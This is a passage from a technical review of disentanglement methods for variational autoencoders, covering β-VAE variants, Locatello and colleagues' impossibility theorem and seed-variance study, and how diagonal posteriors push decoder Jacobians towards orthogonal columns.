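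On the simple shapes, the best FactorVAE setting scored about 0.82 and the best β-VAE setting about 0.73, averaged over ten random seeds, both with a reconstruction error of around 45. On 3D Shapes, a set of coloured 3D scenes with six factors, the best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's error was 1.5% lower (3,515 against 3,570). Neither model reliably captured shape in either data set. FactorVAE's lead on the simple shapes may also depend on the choice of score, because the new and old scores had a correlation of only 0.40.

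Chen and colleagues plotted MIG against the full VAE objective, which combines reconstruction and the KL term, so their curves don't isolate the loss of detail. β-TCVAE had the better trade-off and the highest median MIG on the simple shapes and on synthetic faces, but about half of its runs could still do poorly. FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE on the simple shapes when Chen and colleagues gave it a fully connected network.

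The paper's best evidence for total correlation as the cause is an experiment that removed the penalty on information entirely. The results did not change significantly, which counts against the idea that this penalty separates the factors, though the posterior was still diagonal. β-TCVAEs also had a higher MIG than β-VAEs with the same total correlation. A β-VAE can lower its total correlation partly by carrying less information, which does not improve MIG.

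Lowering the penalty on information brought back some small factors. On chairs, β-TCVAE had latents for the material and for the rotation of swivel legs, which the β-VAE lacked. On photographs of celebrities, Chen and colleagues listed 15 attributes, but they labelled one latent both "mustache" and "glasses" and another both "smile" and "shadow". Someone who knew only one of the two labels would sometimes predict the wrong change. Chen and colleagues chose the labels themselves, and neither they nor Kim and Mnih tested whether other people could interpret the latents. Kim and Mnih considered human judgement of traversals "too time-consuming and subjective" for comparing methods.

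### Learning β during training

Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, left the three-part split aside and made the weights of the two original terms trainable. With R for the reconstruction loss and K for the KL term, their loss is

R/a + K/b + a + b

The network learns a and b along with its other parameters, and the effective β is a/b. The last two terms stop a and b from growing without limit.

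Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives a = √R and b = √K, so at the optimum β = √(R/K). The learned β therefore reflects the relative size of the two losses, and nothing in the formula measures separation. Rescaling the pixel values would change β. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues also chose the batch size and the length of training using Higgins and colleagues' score on held-out images, and computing that score requires known factors.

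They then trained an ordinary β-VAE with β fixed at the value L-VAE had learned. The table compares the two models, using Higgins and colleagues' score, on the simple shapes (dSprites), two sets of robot-arm images (MPI3D and Isaac3D) and a set of living-room scenes (Falcor3D).

| Data set | Learned β | Error, L-VAE | Error, fixed β | Score, L-VAE | Score, fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1.39 | 21.14 | 18.13 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
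| MPI3D | 1.05 | 10.79 | 10.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Falcor3D | 2.34 | 97.97 | 98.36 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Isaac3D | 0.95 | 12.97 | 12.35 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues present these results as evidence for adjusting the weights during training, but the fixed β had the lower error on three of the four data sets and the higher score on three. L-VAE has a clearly higher MIG on dSprites (0.30 against 0.16) and Isaac3D (0.17 against 0.07), but a lower one on Falcor3D. The method may save a search for β, but these results don't show that learning β gives a better code than fixing it.

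In the experiments on MPI3D, increasing the regularisation from β = 1 to β = 2 raised the reconstruction error from 11.21 to 15.31. Whether it also worsened separation depends on the measure, since Higgins and colleagues' score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 while Kim and Mnih's rose from 0.32 to 0.44.

On Falcor3D the reconstruction error instead fell, from 215 at β = 1 to 105 at β = 4. A heavier KL penalty can't improve the reconstructions of a fully optimised model, so the difference must come from training, or from choosing runs by score rather than by error. Models compared at different β often differ in other ways too. To assess interpretability, Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues used six scores and their own reading of face traversals.

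### Adding detail with a second model

Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Multi-β VAE*, accepted the blur at high β and added a second stage to remove it. They first trained a single VAE for a whole range of penalties. Its encoder and decoder receive a number b between 0 and 1, and the objective is

(1 − b) · E[log p(x|z)] − b · KL

At b = 0 the model is a plain autoencoder, and at b = ½ it is an ordinary VAE. At b = 1 only the penalty remains, and the code carries no information about the input. In the usual notation, β = b/(1 − b). The second stage is a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps. It learns to move a code from a high b towards b = 0, where the decoder can produce a sharp image.

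The second stage does make the images sharper, but it can't recover information that the first code has lost. If the code doesn't contain the earring, the diffusion model can only add one that suits the face. Uppal and colleagues saw this effect in their own samples, which were closer to the original image when the code had a smaller b.

On photographs of celebrities, the two-stage model had a reported FID of 17.9, compared with 99.8 for a β-VAE. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so realistic detail improves the score even if it is the wrong detail. The disentanglement score, which measures how exclusively single latents capture labelled attributes, was 0.378, compared with 0.088 for the β-VAE. DisDiff, an earlier diffusion-based method, came closer, with a disentanglement score of 0.305 and an FID of 18.3. The two-stage face model was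 also trained with a perceptual loss and an adversarial network, which both favour sharp images, so its design alone doesn't account for the gap to the β-VAE.

On synthetic images, the separation was about as good as that of the 2018 methods. The MIG on 3D Shapes was 0.422, against 0.411 for FactorVAE and 0.406 for β-TCVAE, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.19. Uppal and colleagues got this result by trying 500 values of b and keeping the one with the best score, which is possible only when the factors are known. That value was 0.42, equivalent to a β of about 0.7, which is lower than an ordinary VAE's.

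Uppal and colleagues add noise of the same strength to every latent. Rotating the whole code therefore changes neither term of the objective, so any alignment between the latents and the factors must come from something else, such as the network's architecture. They showed that moving along one direction of the code changed age consistently across faces, but they didn't ask other people to interpret the latents.

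### Measuring structure without known factors

All the scores so far need labelled factors or attributes, which most data sets lack. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, proposed an index that does without them, and a model, bfVAE, that combines Burgess and colleagues' capacity target C with FactorVAE's penalty:

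reconstruction loss + β |KL − C| + γ · (total correlation)

Computing the index means varying each latent in turn and recording how much each output feature changes, which gives each latent a profile over the features. The index is 1 if the profiles don't overlap and 0 if they are identical, and it is lower if the latents leave many features unaffected or if one latent causes most of the change. Lang and colleagues describe it as a proxy for separation. It suits tables of named measurements better than images, where the features are pixels. A latent that moves a shape horizontally and one that moves it vertically change nearly the same pixels, so the index would be close to 0 even though the two are perfectly disentangled.

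They compared bfVAE with an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE, FactorVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between latents. The seven data sets were two simulated tables, wine measurements, football statistics, gene activity in tumours, handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. The table gives the results for the photographs.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Index | Informative latents |
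|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 10.16 | 0.029 | 10 |
| FactorVAE | 10.36 | 0.052 | 8 |
| bfVAE | 11.07 | 0.116 | 14 |
| β-VAE, β = 150 | 19.58 | 0 | 1 |

At β = 150 the model lost nearly all its latents, which ruined the reconstructions and left nothing to separate. On the digits, a β of 20 also raised the error, from 3.28 to 5.11, and lowered the index from 0.078 to 0.053. bfVAE's β on the photographs was 100, not much smaller than 150, but its penalty applies only to deviations from a target of 125 nats, so it doesn't push the code towards carrying no information. Its index is four times that of the ordinary VAE, though still low on a scale that runs to 1.

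The β-VAE results on tables need a different reading because, on four of the five tables, Lang and colleagues set β between 0.03 and 0.3, which makes the penalty weaker than in an ordinary VAE. On the smaller simulated table, the β-VAE showed the usual trade-off, with a much lower error than the ordinary VAE (0.64 against 2.18) but also a lower index (0.37 against 0.54). On the football statistics, with only 102 training examples, it had both a lower error (2.75 against 3.53) and a higher index (0.197 against 0.031). Its index there was also higher than bfVAE's 0.132.

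The profiles may be more useful to a reader than the index. On the wine data, one of bfVAE's latents mainly affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and Lang and colleagues called it the acidity profile. Another affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and sulphur dioxide, which they linked to flavour. Because the features have names, a wine chemist could check these descriptions against the profiles, which is harder to do for a latent that changes a face. But a profile gives only the size of each change, so a reader can't tell from it whether raising the first latent makes the wine more or less acidic. Lang and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could predict this from their descriptions.

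## Twelve thousand models and an impossibility theorem

The methods described so far try to find the factors from the data alone, and researchers use labels only to score the results. Locatello and colleagues proved that this can't work in general, then trained more than 12,000 models to see how well six methods work in practice. Their comparison appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at a conference in 2019.

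### Two explanations for the same data

Take a data set of rectangles in which the log width a and the log height b are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating the point (a, b) by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

w₁ = (a + b)/√2 and w₂ = (b − a)/√2

w₁ and w₂ each have a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ Var(b) − ½ Var(a) = 0, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. The pair (w₁, w₂) therefore has the same distribution as (a, b), although each new number depends on both old ones. A change in height alone therefore changes both w₁ and w₂.

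One program could draw rectangles by sampling a width a and a height b. Another could sample w₁ and w₂ and convert them to a width and a height. Both would produce the same rectangles with the same frequencies, so no number of rectangles could show which program drew them. Yet a code with one latent for width and one for height is disentangled if the first program made the data and entangled if the second did.

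A person could interpret either code, because w₁ is a multiple of the log area and w₂ is a multiple of the log of the height-to-width ratio. But a code rotated by 20 degrees would fit the data just as well, and its two numbers would have no obvious names.

The theorem extends this to any prior that has a density and treats two or more latents as independent. For every such prior, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from codes to codes such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every number in f(z) depends on every latent in z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j at almost every point.

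The proof converts the prior to the normal case and back. Let G replace each latent with its cumulative probability, the share of the prior that lies below its value. This gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let H replace each of these with the standard normal value that has the same cumulative probability. Then multiply by an orthogonal matrix A, which rotates or reflects the code and so leaves the standard normal distribution unchanged, and undo the first two steps:

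f(z) = G⁻¹(H⁻¹(A · H(G(z))))

G and H act on each latent separately, so all the mixing comes from A. By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ times slopes that are almost never zero, so the remaining step is to find matrices without zero entries. Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. The diagonal entries are 1 − 2vᵢ² and the others are −2vᵢvⱼ, so for nearly any choice of v, none of them is zero.

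The map f has to go through the normal distribution because most priors change when rotated. Two uniform latents fill a square, and a square rotated by 45 degrees no longer covers the same region. If A is this 45-degree rotation, f sends the code (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.18). Raising only the second latent to 0.6 gives about (0.86, 0.23), so both outputs change, but the mapped codes still fill the original square evenly.

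### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a method that would recover the factors of any data set without assumptions about the model and the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data. Similar results for nonlinear independent component analysis go back to Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999.

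A method can still succeed, but only if its assumptions make it favour one of the equivalent codes over the others and the factors in the data match that code. A VAE with a diagonal posterior can favour one code because its objective depends on the noise in the code as well as the distribution of data the model generates. The theorem compares only the distributions of generated data, so two codes that are equivalent under it can have different training losses, as in Burgess and colleagues' explanation of β-VAEs.

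It is harder to guarantee that the favoured code matches the factors in the data, because the noise does not ensure that the favoured directions are the ones a person would name.

### How much depends on the random seed

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six methods at six penalty strengths each, with 50 random seeds, on seven data sets. The methods were β-VAE, Burgess and colleagues' method of raising the capacity during training, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latents. Four of the data sets were versions of the simple shapes: the original, one with random colours, one with a noisy background, and one with patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shapes. The other three were 3D Shapes and sets of images of cars and toys.

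They gave each model six disentanglement scores, including MIG, the disentanglement part of DCI, and the scores proposed by Higgins and colleagues and by Kim and Mnih. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study with pictures of a real robot arm and a seventh score, and covered over 14,000 models in total.

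They checked reconstructions by looking at examples from one randomly chosen model per data set. The reconstructions were blurry but recognisable on most of the sets with 3D objects, but lost the shape when the background was *The Scream*. They did not report how much reconstruction accuracy falls as the score rises.

The method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores, averaged over scores and data sets. The method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, which sets the initial weights and the other random choices in training. The table breaks down the variance in MIG in the same way. Its strength column gives the increase in explained variance from adding the penalty strength.

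| Data set | Method (%) | Strength (%) | Seed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 26 | 46 | 28 |
| Coloured shapes | 26 | 50 | 24 |
| Noisy background | 11 | 18 | 71 |
| *The Scream* background | 45 | 21 | 34 |
| 3D Shapes | 20 | 39 | 41 |
| Cars | 34 | 25 | 41 |
| Toys | 71 | 17 | 12 |

The method mattered most on the toys and on *The Scream*. Burgess and colleagues' method did poorly on *The Scream*, so part of the 45% there may reflect that one failure rather than differences among all six methods. No method was consistently best across the data sets. The shares also depend on which strengths the experimenters tried, since a wider range would probably have made strength look more important.

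In many cases, a lucky seed with a poor penalty strength beat an unlucky seed with a good one. Traversals from a single model can therefore show that a method can produce a tidy code, but not how often it does.

### Choosing a model without labels

With this much variation, a user has to train several models and pick one. Locatello and colleagues checked whether the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective or the total correlation could guide the choice, since none of them requires labels. None was consistently related to the disentanglement scores.

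They also tested whether good settings found on data with known factors work elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they chose the method and strength that scored best for one seed, trained a model with a different seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. On the same data set and with the same score, the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% if the score was different too. In the extended study, the figures were 81.9%, 59.6% and 52.7%. For someone with unlabelled data, settings borrowed from a benchmark are only slightly better than a random pick, and they don't help with choosing among seeds.

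Even with labels, it can be unclear which model is more disentangled, because the scores measure different things. The extended study compares a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE trained on 3D Shapes whose traversals look about equally clean. The FactorVAE has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the DIP-VAE has the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77). MIG penalises spreading a factor across several latents, but doesn't penalise a latent that encodes several factors. In principle, if one latent gave every combination of size and colour its own value and the other latents ignored both, MIG would be perfect for these two factors, even though a reader would find two meanings in that latent.

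### Samples and means

The decoder of a VAE receives the noisy sample z during training, but people who inspect the code afterwards usually look at the mean μ. Locatello and colleagues tested whether samples and means behave alike. For each model, they encoded 10,000 images, fitted one normal distribution to the samples and another to the means, and calculated the total correlation of each. A high value is clear evidence that the latents are dependent, but a low value is little evidence that they are independent, because this method detects only linear dependence.

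Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the samples, but they raised the total correlation of the means substantially in β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs, and less in FactorVAEs. The exception was the first version of DIP-VAE, which directly penalises correlations between means and kept them low throughout. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports the same gap between samples and means for β-TCVAE and FactorVAE.

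Two latents are enough to reproduce the gap. With a diagonal posterior, the noise adds σ² to the variance of each latent but doesn't change their covariance, so any correlation between the means is weaker in the samples. Suppose two nearly collapsed latents each have Var(μ) = 0.01 and σ² = 0.99, and their means have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance is 0.009 and the total variance of each latent is 1, so the samples have a correlation of only 0.009. The total correlation is 0.83 nats for the means and about 0.00004 nats for the samples. A penalty computed from samples is therefore almost unaffected by the dependence between the means.

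This example suggests that the problem lies mainly in latents that carry little information. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026), which reproduces an earlier finding by Bonheme and Grzes, supports this. In the mean codes of β-VAEs, active latents had an average absolute correlation of 0.03 to 0.04 with one another. Collapsed latents had correlations of about 0.17 to 0.23, both with active latents and among themselves, even though their signal was very faint, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of a signal. Someone reading the means should therefore discard the collapsed latents first. The remaining latents may then be nearly uncorrelated, but by the rotation argument, each may still not correspond to one factor.

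### Whether separated codes help later learning

A common argument for disentanglement is that a later model could learn from fewer examples if the factors were already separate. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors from the mean codes, with 10 to 10,000 labelled examples. They measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000.

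Higher disentanglement scores correlated with higher accuracy on the simple shapes and, to some degree, on 3D Shapes, but less or not at all on other data sets such as the cars. Even where they correlated, the cause was unclear, because some scores may partly measure how much information the code contains. Higher scores did not reliably correlate with higher efficiency.

The main exception was on 3D Shapes, where boosted decision trees were more efficient with codes that had a higher MIG or DCI score. This makes sense because each split in a decision tree usually uses one latent, while logistic regression, the other classifier, combines all the latents and can undo a rotation by changing its weights. The efficiency measure is also flawed, because a code from which nothing can be predicted gets a high ratio when both accuracies are low.

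Predicting the factors is a narrow test of usefulness. The extended study cites other work in which disentangled codes did help with fairness and abstract visual reasoning. Neither version of the study tested whether a person could interpret the latents.

### Agreement between runs

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019), Duan, Matthey, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way to choose models without labels. They assumed that disentangled models resemble one another, while each entangled model is entangled in its own way. This assumption relies on a theory by Rolínek and colleagues that VAE training makes the columns of the decoder Jacobian perpendicular and so favours particular axes.

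Their method trains a model many times with different seeds and compares the trained models in pairs. For each latent that isn't collapsed, it measures the similarity to every latent in the other model, ignoring order and sign. It then squares the latent's highest similarity and divides by the sum of all its similarities. Similarities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.81, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The score for a pair is the average of these values over both models' latents, and a model's final score is the median over its pairs.

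On 3,600 models trained on the simple shapes and 3D Shapes, the method's ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four label-based scores, or 0.60 if models with different settings were also compared. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so the method agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Five comparisons per model were enough for a reasonable ranking.

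Duan and colleagues list several limits. The method can't pick out one good model among many bad ones, because no other model will have learned a similar representation. It also tends to favour models that capture fewer factors, because these models often separate the factors more cleanly. Agreement between models shows that a code is reproducible, but people may still be unable to read it. Every run on the rectangles might learn area and proportion when the user wanted width and height. Duan and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, because several descriptions can be equally valid. Colour, for instance, can be described by hue and saturation or as a mixture of red, green and blue. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposed another method but still described choosing a model without labels as an open problem.

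### A hundred labels

The theorem no longer applies once a method uses the factor values for some of the images. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four data sets to find out how many labelled images are necessary. They found that 100 labelled images (0.01% of the simple shapes and 0.5% of the cars) were enough to identify good models with MIG and DCI. This still worked when the labels were coarse or 10% of them were random, and it worked somewhat less well when they covered only two factors.

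Locatello and colleagues also used the labels in training, adding a loss that pushes the mean of each labelled latent towards the value of its matching factor. With 100 labelled images, this beat using the labels only for model selection in 70.5% of trials. It also helps a reader, because each labelled latent gets a known name and the loss favours values that rise with the factor. This rules out a scrambled order, which most disentanglement scores don't penalise.

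In their view, choosing models by looking at traversals, as Higgins and colleagues did, is also a form of supervision, and researchers should say so. A few labels can replace this inspection. They take little effort to collect and make the supervision more explicit. But someone has to know the factors to label them, so labels don't help discover unknown concepts, which Peng and colleagues consider the best use of sparse autoencoders.

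### Factors that occur together

In all the data sets of the large study, the factors varied independently. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of factors that don't. Tall people tend to have long feet, though one can easily imagine changing one without the other. Suppose height and foot length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. A code with a separate latent for each would have a total correlation of about 0.51 nats if the noise is small. In a β-VAE with β = 4, this adds about 2 nats to the loss. The model can avoid this penalty by using one latent for overall size and another for foot length relative to height, since these two are uncorrelated.

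Träuble and colleagues prove a more general version. If the factors are dependent and the prior treats the latents as independent, then, under mild smoothness conditions, a model can match the data's distribution exactly only if its code is entangled. A disentangled model would generate tall people with tiny feet too often. In Locatello and colleagues' theorem, a disentangled code fits the data as well as many entangled ones do, but here it fits worse than an entangled one.

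To test this, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models with the same six methods on data in which they had linked pairs of factors. In one version of 3D Shapes, they made the object's size depend strongly on the viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on this version, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size and angle in two latents. One latent followed the trend of size and angle increasing together, and the other captured the smaller deviations from that trend. The β-VAE latent that turned an elderly man into a younger woman may have mixed age and gender for a similar reason, if the older celebrities in the photographs were more often men.

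*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even when every factor is labelled, no code can keep correlated factors in statistically independent parts. Its method requires only conditional independence instead. Träuble and colleagues could separate correlated factors after training by using a small number of labels. They also separated them using pairs of images that share some factors, such as neighbouring frames of a video. This approach doesn't need the factors' values, and *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) describes a setting of this kind in which the factors are identifiable in theory.

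## Removing the independence of the noise: what actually separates the latents

All six methods that Locatello and colleagues compared used a diagonal posterior, so the comparison could not show how much of the separation depends on this restriction. Three groups have tested this dependence directly by keeping the noise and the penalty but allowing the noise to be correlated between latents. In each case, the latents aligned with the factors much less closely.

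### An objective with no preferred directions

Rotating the whole code of a trained VAE, including the noise, leaves the reconstructions unchanged as long as the decoder undoes the rotation. The KL term stays the same too. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ over k latents, it is

KL = ½ (‖μ‖² + tr Σ − log det Σ − k)

Here tr Σ is the sum of the noise variances, and det Σ measures how much of the latent space the noise fills. Rotating the code changes neither of these, nor the length of μ, so the objective has the same value for every rotation.

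*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) proves this for any prior that is the same in every direction, such as the standard normal.

The diagonal posterior breaks this symmetry. If two latents have independent noise with variances 0.01 and 0.25, rotating them by 45 degrees gives each a noise variance of 0.13 and their noise a covariance of magnitude 0.12. An encoder that outputs only a variance for each latent can't represent this covariance, so it has to use noise that fits less well. The "by accident" in Rolínek and colleagues' title refers to this side effect of a convenient approximation.

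### What the noise costs

To see which rotation is best, Rolínek and colleagues split the reconstruction error in two. One part would remain even if the decoder received the exact mean μ, and the noise causes the rest. For small noise, the second part depends on the decoder Jacobian J. Column j of this matrix, cⱼ, gives the change in each output value per unit of change in latent j. If the noise is independent across latents, it adds an average squared error of

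Σ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ²

Their worked example is a linear decoder that turns two latents, x and y, into three outputs:

(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

The columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths of 50 and 3, so the noise costs 50σx² + 3σy². The KL term charges −½ log σ² for each latent, so a given KL budget fixes the product σxσy. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best choice is therefore 50σx² = 3σy², and the cost is

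2√(50 · 3) · σxσy ≈ 24.5 σxσy

(Rolínek and colleagues write the common factor as e^(−C), but their constraint gives e^(−C/2). This does not affect the comparison below.) If σxσy is 0.01, for instance, σx is about 0.05 and σy about 0.20. The model encodes x more precisely than y because errors in x harm the reconstruction more.

If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation, the new columns have squared lengths of 30.5 and 22.5. The lowest possible reconstruction loss rises to 2√(30.5 · 22.5) ≈ 52.4 times σxσy, more than double its previous value for the same KL. Both latents now strongly affect the output, so the model can't save capacity by making one of them noisy.

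The original code isn't quite the best one either, because its columns have an inner product of 4 − 3 − 5 = −4 and so aren't orthogonal. A rotation by about 5 degrees makes them orthogonal and lowers the cost to 2√134 ≈ 23.2, the lowest any rotation can reach. This is because the two columns span a parallelogram with an area of √134, and rotating the code changes the lengths of the sides but not the area. The product of the side lengths is at least the area, and equals it only if the sides meet at a right angle. Hadamard's inequality extends this to any number of latents. The small gain from the last 5 degrees suggests that the pressure towards exact orthogonality is weak once a code is nearly aligned.

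In a non-linear decoder, J varies from input to input. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total KL, minimising the sum of the logarithms of the reconstruction errors caused by the noise makes the columns of J orthogonal at every input, and that every local minimum is global. The proof lets the rotation vary freely between inputs, whereas a real network has to produce all the rotations with one set of weights. It also assumes that each latent either has little noise or has collapsed. They checked this assumption on five data sets, and the simplified KL term that follows from it stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of training.

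### Letting the noise be correlated

Rolínek and colleagues then trained β-VAEs with β = 4 and five latents on the simple shapes, some with the usual diagonal-covariance encoder and some with one that outputs a full covariance matrix. Their score resembles MIG but measures how well each latent predicts a factor instead of mutual information. The diagonal models averaged 0.33 and the full-covariance models 0.12. A plain autoencoder, with no noise and no penalty, scored 0.09, so noise and a heavier penalty together added very little without the diagonal restriction.

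The decoders also differed in how far their columns were from orthogonal. On a measure where 0 means exactly orthogonal, the β-VAE scored 0.76 and the full-covariance model scored 1.73, close to the 1.86 of decoders with random weights. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those whose decoders had more nearly orthogonal columns also had higher disentanglement scores.

Simon and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a different replacement. Their encoder passes its noise through a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that can turn simple noise into a complicated distribution. They kept the β-VAE's architecture and training procedure and averaged their results over ten seeds. The table gives the results of both studies.

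| Data set | Replacement | Score | Diagonal posterior | Replacement posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Full covariance | Similar to MIG | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Simple shapes | Flow | MIG | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| Simple shapes | Flow | DCI disentanglement | 0.188 | 0.098 |
| 3D Shapes | Flow | MIG | 0.228 | 0.062 |
| 3D Shapes | Flow | DCI disentanglement | 0.535 | 0.184 |

The full-covariance model better isolates the effect of correlated noise, because a flow also changes the noise's shape. But the flow results are very consistent. On 3D Shapes, the standard deviation of the DCI score was 0.30 for the β-VAE and 0.04 for the flow version, so some β-VAEs separated the factors well and others didn't, while nearly all the flow models did badly. This difference would be much less visible in Higgins and colleagues' score, which fell only from 0.97 to 0.80.

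The result counts against Chen and colleagues' view that β-VAEs work because they penalise total correlation. The flow version has the same KL term, and therefore the same pressure towards independent latents, but it loses most of the separation. Chen and colleagues could not have seen this, because they always kept the diagonal posterior.

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, varied both the penalty and the posterior. On the simple shapes, with five runs per setting, MIG broadly rose with β for diagonal posteriors but showed no clear trend for full covariances. A larger β therefore seems to help only when the noise is independent.

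Allen also compared the two kinds of model on photographs of celebrities, where reconstruction quality matters more. The two models reconstructed the photographs about equally well at every β, so the diagonal restriction appears to do little harm to reconstruction. In the diagonal model, Allen found separate latents for the shade of the background, its colour, the direction of the face and the lighting. These were less distinct in the full-covariance model. The diagonal model also had a sharp divide between active and inactive latents, whereas activity in the full-covariance model declined gradually from one latent to the next, which would leave a reader with more latents to examine. The descriptions of the latents are Allen's interpretation of the traversals.

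### From an approximation to an exact identity

Rolínek and colleagues' argument applies to small noise and relies on the decoder's errors. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, start from the encoder instead. For a given decoder and input, the best covariance for the noise depends on JᵀJ, the matrix of inner products between the columns of J. If the encoder can output only diagonal covariances, training pushes JᵀJ towards a diagonal matrix too, which would make the columns of J orthogonal. They note that other restrictions on the noise would encourage other structures in the decoder. In principle, a designer could allow correlated noise within a pair of latents but not between that pair and the rest, so that the pair together encodes something two-dimensional, such as position.

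Their relation was an approximation, and Allen gives an exact one. If the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise with variance s², the best covariance satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · E[JᵀJ − H]

where I is the identity matrix and E is the average over the posterior. H adds up the second derivatives of the outputs, each multiplied by the current error in that output. An encoder with a diagonal posterior can satisfy this equation in full only if the right-hand side is diagonal too.

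For a linear decoder, H is zero and J is constant. In the example above, with β = s² = 1, the ideal Σ⁻¹ has 51 and 4 on the diagonal and −4 off it. The best diagonal posterior can't reproduce the −4, so the VAE objective falls 0.04 nats short of what correlated noise would achieve. After the 45-degree rotation, the shortfall is 0.69 nats. There is no shortfall when the decoder's columns are orthogonal.

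As s² shrinks towards zero, the two shortfalls approach 0.06 and 0.82 nats. Each limit is the logarithm of the product of the column lengths divided by the area the columns span. The same quantity is the penalty in *independent mechanism analysis*, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021. The method is based on the idea that each factor should affect the data through its own mechanism, which it expresses as orthogonal columns. *Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) argues that VAEs with non-linear decoders also perform independent mechanism analysis in this limit, and that β affects the column lengths in the same way as s².

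Simon and colleagues treat this as proven, but Allen reports several errors in the proof. One step relies on the inequality |‖a‖² − ‖b‖²| ≤ ‖a − b‖², which fails for a = 3 and b = 2, where the left side is 5 and the right side is 1. Neither the linear calculation nor the experiments with correlated noise need this step, so the objection affects how far the theory extends, not whether the effect exists.

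Allen also asks what a decoder needs besides orthogonal columns. The definition of disentanglement here is statistical. The distribution of the decoder's outputs must split into independent parts, with one latent controlling each part. Allen proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The columns of J are orthogonal, with each latent following one of the decoder's own principal directions.
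2. The length of each column depends only on its own latent.

Polar coordinates meet the first condition but not the second. If the latents are a distance r and an angle θ, and the decoder outputs the point (r cos θ, r sin θ), the two columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal everywhere. But the length of the second column is r, the other latent, because the same change in angle moves a distant point further than a near one. By Allen's definition this code is entangled, although most people would find it easy to interpret.

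The identity only pushes a VAE towards these conditions. It constrains averages over each posterior, so off-diagonal entries in JᵀJ can cancel against entries in H, or against entries of the opposite sign elsewhere in the posterior. It does not constrain regions of the latent space that no posterior covers. The second condition also follows only approximately. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why disentanglement varies so much between runs.

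They also suggest that β matters because a larger β widens the posteriors, which extends the region where the pressure applies. If so, the model may need wide posteriors for only part of training. When Allen tested this on the simple shapes, a constant β of 1 gave good separation but blurry images, while a constant 0.001 gave sharp images but poor separation. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave good results on both. This resembles Burgess and colleagues' method of gradually raising the capacity.

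### Orthogonality without noise

If noise separates the latents by making the columns orthogonal, a model without noise should also separate them when something else makes the columns orthogonal. Simon and colleagues proved that orthogonality can be enough to identify the factors, then tested the prediction.

Their theorem assumes that the data come from the factors through a smooth, invertible map whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns everywhere. A further assumption rules out what they call "purely joint variation". Roughly, if changing the factors one at a time leaves the relation between two models' directions unchanged, then changing several factors together must leave it unchanged too. The map must also behave well at the extremes of each factor's range. Finally, one of two conditions has to hold for the factors themselves:

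- The factors are independent, and at most one of them has a normal distribution.
- The factors may be dependent, but their ranges are bounded and every combination of values can occur.

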